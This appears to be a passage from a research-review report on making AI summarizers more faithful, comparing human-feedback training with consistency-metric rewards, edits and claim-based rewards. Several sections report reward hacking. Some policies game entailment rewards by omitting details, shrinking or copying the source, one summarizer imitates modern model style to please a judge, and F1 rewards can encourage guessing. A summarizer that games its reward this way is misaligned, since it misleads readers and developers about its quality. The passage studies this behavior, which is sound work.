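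The method raised both consistency metrics for every model. On XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART and from 59.7 to 75.8 for GPT-J, both of which had learned from the flawed references. LLaMA and DeepSeek, which the researchers hadn't fine-tuned on those references, had less room to improve. AlignScore rose from 86.1 to 88.7 for LLaMA and from 82.5 to 83.2 for DeepSeek. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek gained little because their labels were too coarse, since they used the metrics to score only the final summary and not the reasoning before it, which could also contain mistakes.

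Training on pairs of similar summaries seems to have improved faithfulness. BART's AlignScore on XSum reached 86.6 when the two summaries in each pair were nearly identical. When the second summary was generated by random sampling and had little in common with the first, the score was only 72.0. In OpenAI's comparisons, the two summaries could differ in length, coverage and style as well as accuracy, and any of these differences could influence the rater's choice.

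But pairs of similar summaries need accurate labels. An earlier method, model-based preference optimization, always labels the most probable summary as better, which is right on average but often wrong when the two summaries are similar. When Ye and colleagues applied it to pairs of the most probable summary and one generated word by word, BART's AlignScore on XSum fell from 61.9 to 36.3.

The evidence for requiring the metrics to agree is more mixed than the paper suggests. Dropping the pairs on which they disagreed raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 78.5 to 86.6 in one setting. Across all 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair, dropping them raised the score in 11 and lowered it in 5, four of which were on TL;DR.

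### Better consistency scores, less preferred summaries

Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between summaries of 500 sources from each dataset. The percentages show how often it preferred the model trained on TL;DR with the two metrics.

| Model | Against the model before training | Against the model after human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 46.8% | 42.8% |
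| LLaMA | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek | 40.8% | not tested |

With 500 sources, each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so all three losses to the feedback-trained models are larger than chance would explain. The most common reason in GPT-4o-mini's explanations was that the other summary contained more detail, even though its instructions included a warning against unimportant details. Training on the consistency metrics apparently led the models to leave out more information, which lowers the risk of an error.

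This resembles the preference for coverage in OpenAI's 2020 ratings, but GPT-4o-mini's choices aren't a substitute for those of human raters. The researchers note that the model was trained to match human preferences, which may favor the feedback-trained summaries. The results also don't show that readers would be right to prefer these summaries, since a reader who knew that a summary's extra details were less reliable might choose the shorter one.

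The evidence for the consistency gains is also limited. No person checked the summaries for errors. SummaC, one of the two training metrics, belongs to the same entailment-based family as AlignScore and FactCC, so the models could have learned to exploit a weakness that all three share. Copying more from the source would also raise these scores. The published results also use whichever type of training pair gave the higher AlignScore for each model. This choice makes little difference on TL;DR, but for GPT-J on XSum the other type of pair gave 70.9 instead of 75.8.

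### Why scores for current assistants don't isolate human feedback

A benchmark score for a current assistant reflects all of its training, which can include imitation, human comparisons, preferences from other models and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Measuring the effect of human feedback would require comparing the same model immediately before and after that stage, but developers often release only the finished assistant, or the assistant and the pretrained model. As GPT-3's results show, a pretrained model can seem unfaithful mainly because it misinterprets the request.

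Training for reasoning makes the comparison even harder. It often rewards the model for correct answers, for instance to mathematics problems, which requires no human preferences. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) cites evaluations in which reasoning models tended to hallucinate more than comparable models without this training. If a newer assistant adds unsupported content to its summaries more often than an older one, the cause could be reasoning training, even if the human feedback did not change.

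*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its tests use questions and answers, not summaries. One test shows the model two candidate answers and counts a wrong judgment about them as a "hallucination". Several of the smaller reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so the pairs that include them don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's opposite results on TruthfulQA and closed-domain tasks are another reason not to assume that a change in truthfulness carries over to summaries.

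The definition of an error can also affect the measured error rate more than the training does. Counting questionable and benign additions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate on FaithBench by 35 points. The gap between supervised and feedback-trained models was far smaller in both OpenAI's InstructGPT figures and Ye and colleagues' tests.

A developer could measure the effect much more directly by keeping a copy of an assistant from just before preference training. Both versions would summarize the same sources with the same prompt and sampling method, and people who didn't know which version wrote each summary would check every claim. The developer would also need to compare summaries with similar lengths and amounts of copying. Training a second copy from the same starting point, for the same number of steps but on comparisons that put faithfulness first, would show whether any loss came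 from preference training in general or from what the raters had preferred.

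## Training on rewards that measure consistency

If human preferences limit faithfulness, replacing them with a reward that measures consistency, and changing nothing else, should make summaries more faithful. Several experiments come close to this test, and faithfulness rose in most of them. However, the summaries often also became shorter or reused more of the source's words, which are the easiest ways to raise a consistency score. A gain from the new reward shows that the model could be more faithful, but not why human preferences had been a weaker guide.

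### An entailment classifier as the reward

Roit and colleagues, who also checked OpenAI's released summaries, trained their own summarizer on XSum. They began with a T5 model that had learned from the dataset's references, including the habit of adding facts missing from the article. The model then wrote new summaries, and an entailment classifier estimated the probability that the article supported each one. This classifier was an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on general entailment examples, not on summaries. A KL term held the policy near its starting point, as in OpenAI's training:

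R(x, y) = (1 − α) log P(supported | x, y) − α log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · P(supported | x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the classifier gives the first a 95% chance of being supported and the second a 50% chance. The ideal policy writes the first about 320 times as often as the second when α is 0.1, and 13 times as often under the heavier penalty of 0.2.

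The researchers trained two versions, one with each penalty. The version with the lighter penalty also chose its words more randomly, so the two differ in more than α. Eleven trained workers then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three judgments per summary. They were instructed to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

| System | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise | Average length in words | Words found in the article |
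|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 24% | 63% | 30% | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised T5 | 27% | 62% | 35% | 21.7 | 69% |
| T5 trained only on supported references | 31% | 61% | 34% | 20.7 | 69% |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 39% | 71% | 45% | 20.1 | 72% |
| Entailment reward, lighter penalty | 57% | 78% | 61% | 17.7 | 75% |

The share of supported summaries doubled under the lighter penalty. Even if the three judgments of each summary count as one, the 95% interval for the gain is about 16 to 42 percentage points. The gain under the heavier penalty is less certain, with an interval from about −1 to 25 points.

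For the model trained only on supported references, the same classifier removed the 40% of training examples whose references it judged unsupported, and the model learned to imitate the rest. This filtering barely helped, but scoring the model's own summaries with the classifier worked much better, perhaps because it penalized the particular unsupported claims the model tended to make.

Raters also found the more faithful summaries more salient, meaning that they better conveyed what mattered in the article. In OpenAI's 2020 data, by contrast, there was sometimes a tradeoff between accuracy and coverage. On XSum, many of the extra details were made up, so leaving them out probably deprived readers of little.

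On TL;DR, the classifier labeled 99.4% of the summaries as supported after this training, about five points more than for either the supervised T5 or OpenAI's larger feedback-trained model. The classifier also supplied the reward, so it isn't a neutral judge. Scores on Q², a metric based on whether the source answers questions about the summary, rose less, from 74.3 to 77.6, and OpenAI's model scored 74.2. OpenAI's model also differs in design and writes longer summaries, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

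### Changing the preferences and keeping the training method

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. They took one GPT-J model trained on TL;DR reference summaries and trained it further with DPO on two different sets of summary pairs. One set was OpenAI's human comparisons. The other needed no raters, because the model's own beam-search summary was always labeled better than one it had sampled at random.

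| Training of GPT-J | AlignScore, beam search | AlignScore, most probable next word |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 89.2 | 83.5 |
| References, then human comparisons | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| References, then beam-search pairs | 91.6 | 86.8 |

(Under beam search, the model trained only on references apparently returned no summary for about a fifth of the posts, so the last column is the fairer comparison.)

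With the same starting model and algorithm, human comparisons lowered the score by about one point and the automatic pairs raised it by two or three. This suggests that the human comparisons were part of the problem. But the two sets also differed in other ways, since the human data had several pairs per post and the automatic data had one. The automatic pairs also contain very little direct information about facts. The rejected summaries came from sampling at such a high temperature that their average AlignScore was 25, so many were probably close to nonsense. The model may mainly have learned to avoid improbable words, which are more often wrong.

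The gain varied by model. For LLaMA 2 on TL;DR, it was 0.4 points under beam search, less than the 3.0 points from a further round of imitation.

Overall preference hardly changed. GPT-3.5 preferred the model trained on automatic pairs to the one trained on human comparisons 50% of the time when both models generated the most probable next word at each step, and 47% of the time with beam search. People preferred it in 51 of 100 cases, but Choi and colleagues had selected the cases so that AlignScore favored each model in 50, which made an even split likely. People agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases, which is a more useful result.

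Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) show the effect of the judge most clearly in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO four times, each time on 92,000 pairs, and changed only how a language model had scored the summaries. Crowd workers then evaluated each version's summaries of 70 documents.

| Feedback used in training | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences containing a key fact |
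|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| 8B judge, one overall score | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| 70B judge, one overall score | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| 70B judge, three separate scores | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| 70B judge, checking each sentence and key fact | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

The size of the judge mattered. With the 8B judge, the summarizer became less faithful than it was without preference training, although it covered more key facts. Roit and colleagues used only one size of classifier, so they couldn't test the effect of size.

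Asking the larger judge for separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness did no better than asking for one overall score. Results improved when the judge checked individual sentences. One reason may be that when the larger judge scored whole summaries, 74% to 81% of the rejected ones came from older models such as BART, so the summarizer could do well by learning to sound like a modern language model. When the judge checked sentences, only 31% of the rejected summaries came from older models.

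Song and colleagues also trained on one quality at a time and scored the results automatically. Training for completeness alone lowered faithfulness from 86.4% to 84.6%, a small but direct example of a preference for coverage making summaries less faithful. Training for faithfulness alone raised faithfulness to 94.2% and lowered completeness by only 0.6 points, while training for conciseness alone lowered completeness by 9 points.

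The choice of training algorithm can matter as much as the feedback. The researchers used the same sentence-level feedback with KTO, which learns from summaries labeled individually as good or bad instead of from pairs. KTO lowered faithfulness from 86.4% to 80.9% but raised conciseness from 45.0% to 78.8%. DPO had raised faithfulness to 93.1%.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how strongly a model preferred faithful summaries to unfaithful ones over the course of its post-training. It found that this preference dropped sharply at the DPO stage for safety-related topics but hardly at all for other topics. The same algorithm ran on all topics, so the safety training data is a more likely cause than DPO itself.

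### How a summarizer can exploit a consistency score

A consistency score measures whether the article supports what a summary says, so it does not penalize omissions. The article about the Harlow Street pool fully supports the summary "The council voted on Tuesday", as well as a copy of the article's first sentence. An entailment reward does not give a higher score to a summary that also explains what the vote was about. Each added detail risks lowering the score, and only the KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving everything out.

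The smallest policy that Roit and colleagues trained, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward in this way, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly under the same settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty works better with a large starting model because it gives uninformative summaries a lower probability. Ye and colleagues had similar trouble when they first tried using metric scores directly as rewards. The summarizer often lost the ability to do its task unless both it and the metric were large.

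Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training under the heavier penalty, to see how the 11-billion-parameter policy was raising its score. In 27, the policy dropped a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter that had led to an arrest. In 13, it used a broader description, such as writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida. It changed the main claim in 16 and replaced a detail in 8. Some summaries were counted more than once.

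Dropping details is often the right way to correct an unsupported claim, so it isn't necessarily cheating. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, workers corrected XSum summaries by hand, under instructions to change as little as possible. Their edits made the summaries about 13% shorter and raised the share of words found in the article from 70% to 79%. The policy with the lighter penalty made its summaries 18% shorter and raised that share from 69% to 75%. It started from different summaries, but the changes are similar enough that much of its shortening could come from correcting unsupported claims. It also wasn't copying whole sentences, since the measure of the length of its copied stretches rose only from 0.8 to 1.0.

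Copying was a bigger problem when Choi and colleagues repeated their method. In each of three rounds, they used the latest model's beam-search summaries as the preferred examples for training the next. The summaries grew more extractive each time, and in one printed example, the third round's summary was nearly identical to the post's title. Faithfulness rose along with the copying, so the later gains may be no larger than copying alone would produce. Ladhak and colleagues proposed this comparison as a control.

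Song and colleagues' best model became more faithful while staying almost as abstractive. Its abstractiveness score was 69.6% before training and 69.1% after. Imitating the most faithful summaries in the dataset also raised faithfulness, to 90.3%, but cut abstractiveness to 55.9%.

### Learning from edits and written feedback

Unlike a comparison between summaries, an edit shows which words made a summary worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that raters describe or correct problems, and later researchers tested versions of this idea.

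In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) used corrections that doctors and scribes made to automatically written clinical notes during their normal work. Their method aligns the two versions word by word. If the model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the editor changed it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the words "patient" and "aspirin" are kept. Training makes kept and added words more probable with the usual loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the word. It makes deleted words such as "daily" less probable with the loss −log(1 − p).

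DPO on the same edits treats the whole original note as rejected, including the parts the editor kept. With a small GPT-2 model, the word-level method produced notes slightly closer to the edited versions, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.394 compared with 0.379 for DPO. Yao and colleagues measured how similar the notes were to the edited versions, not whether the conversation supported them, so the result doesn't show that faithfulness improved. A model penalized for using words that editors had deleted, but not trained on the edited notes, repeated 17% fewer of those words than a model trained only on the edited notes, but it also used 18% fewer of the words editors had added.

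Written instructions can help more directly when a model receives them along with the summary. The XSum study trained an 11-billion-parameter model to revise a summary using the article and a person's instructions, and crowd workers judged 97 of 100 revised summaries more consistent than the originals. This method requires a person to find the error first. On an automatic consistency metric, summaries scored 0.704 before revision, 0.835 when revised without instructions, and 0.904 when revised with them. A model trained to explain the error as well as correct it scored 0.867 without any human help.

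Written feedback can also improve the summarizer itself. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) trained GPT-3 on summaries refined in response to written comments. Combined with simple good-or-bad feedback, this training brought GPT-3 to roughly human-level summarization. The result covers overall quality and doesn't isolate faithfulness.

### Rewarding accuracy and completeness together

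One way to stop a summarizer from saying less is to reward it for what it includes as well. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation and in each note, then checked them against each other. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. The reward is proportional to their F1 score:

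F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A note that makes one safe claim out of a possible 25 has perfect precision but a recall of 4%, so its F1 is about 8%.

Training raised precision from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a second dataset that the model hadn't trained on, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. The reward came from GPT-4o's checks, so a different judge is needed to confirm the gains. No people checked the notes, but GPT-5 compared them. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but was almost evenly split on factuality. (According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 preferred them for factuality too.) GPT-5 also counted fewer unsupported statements in the trained model's notes.

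F1 can also encourage guessing. Suppose a conversation contains 25 claims, and a note makes 20, of which 17 are right and each match a different one of the 25. Its F1 is 2 × 17 / (20 + 25), or 0.756. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being right raises the expected score to 0.761. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, or 38% here. Precision rose in these experiments, so the model evidently didn't guess on a large scale, but a hospital would probably want a stricter rule. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which trained small models to write Thai clinical notes, scores factual grounding and completeness as separate rewards, so a developer could give grounding more weight.

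Rewards for completeness can favor overlong summaries, which is the opposite weakness from consistency scores. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's past activity. Another model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the record from the summary, and the reward depends on how well it succeeds. Because a summary could score well by keeping most of the record, the method subtracts a penalty for length.

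Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), working on a similar task in *MaxIM*, argue that a summarizer rewarded only for helping to predict later answers could make up plausible text that points to the right answer. They add a second term that rewards the summary for depending on its input, and report better factual grounding than with training on task success alone. However, the input is the previous summary plus any new material, so an error in the previous summary could survive, as it could when OpenAI's raters compared book summaries with earlier summaries.

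### Errors that the metric also misses

A metric that replaces human raters has blind spots of its own. On the XSum test set, the classifier judged that the articles supported 95% of the summaries from the lighter-penalty policy, while people accepted 57% of those they checked. In 28 of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, a title the article never mentioned. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on information from its training as well as on the article. Further training against the same classifier would not discourage the additions it accepts.

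The classifier was too lenient, but it estimated the improvement for this policy fairly accurately. The share of summaries it labeled as supported was 31 points higher than for the supervised model, compared with 29 points when people did the labeling. It was less reliable for the policy with the heavier penalty, where it showed a rise of 19 points and human labels showed 12.

Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence on one metric by combining several. Ye and colleagues found that training on a single metric sometimes lowered a model's AlignScore. With one type of training pair, labels from SummaC alone lowered GPT-J's AlignScore on XSum from 59.7 to 54.1, while combining SummaC with SBERTScore raised it to 71.7. Combining metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. A narrow metric leaves obvious gaps. For example, the reward for a meeting-summary system described in *Findings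 of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) checks whether the names in a summary match those in the source. That should catch an invented name, but it could miss a summary in which the library closes instead of the pool, since both appear in the article.

Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, train a summarizer to favor those of its candidate summaries that resemble the others, assuming that invented details appear in only a minority of them. A language-model score for consistency rose by 6.25% on XSum and 3.82% on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with an earlier method that optimized overlap with the reference summaries. The assumption fails when the model invents the same detail in most of its candidates, as it might if its training references often added that kind of detail.

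Human audits can expose errors that all the metrics share, as the check on XSum did, but they depend on careful raters. Even the workers on the XSum correction project, whose job was to find errors, missed many. Roit and colleagues' raters were trained, had a strict rule and judged one-sentence summaries, yet all three agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a summary was supported.
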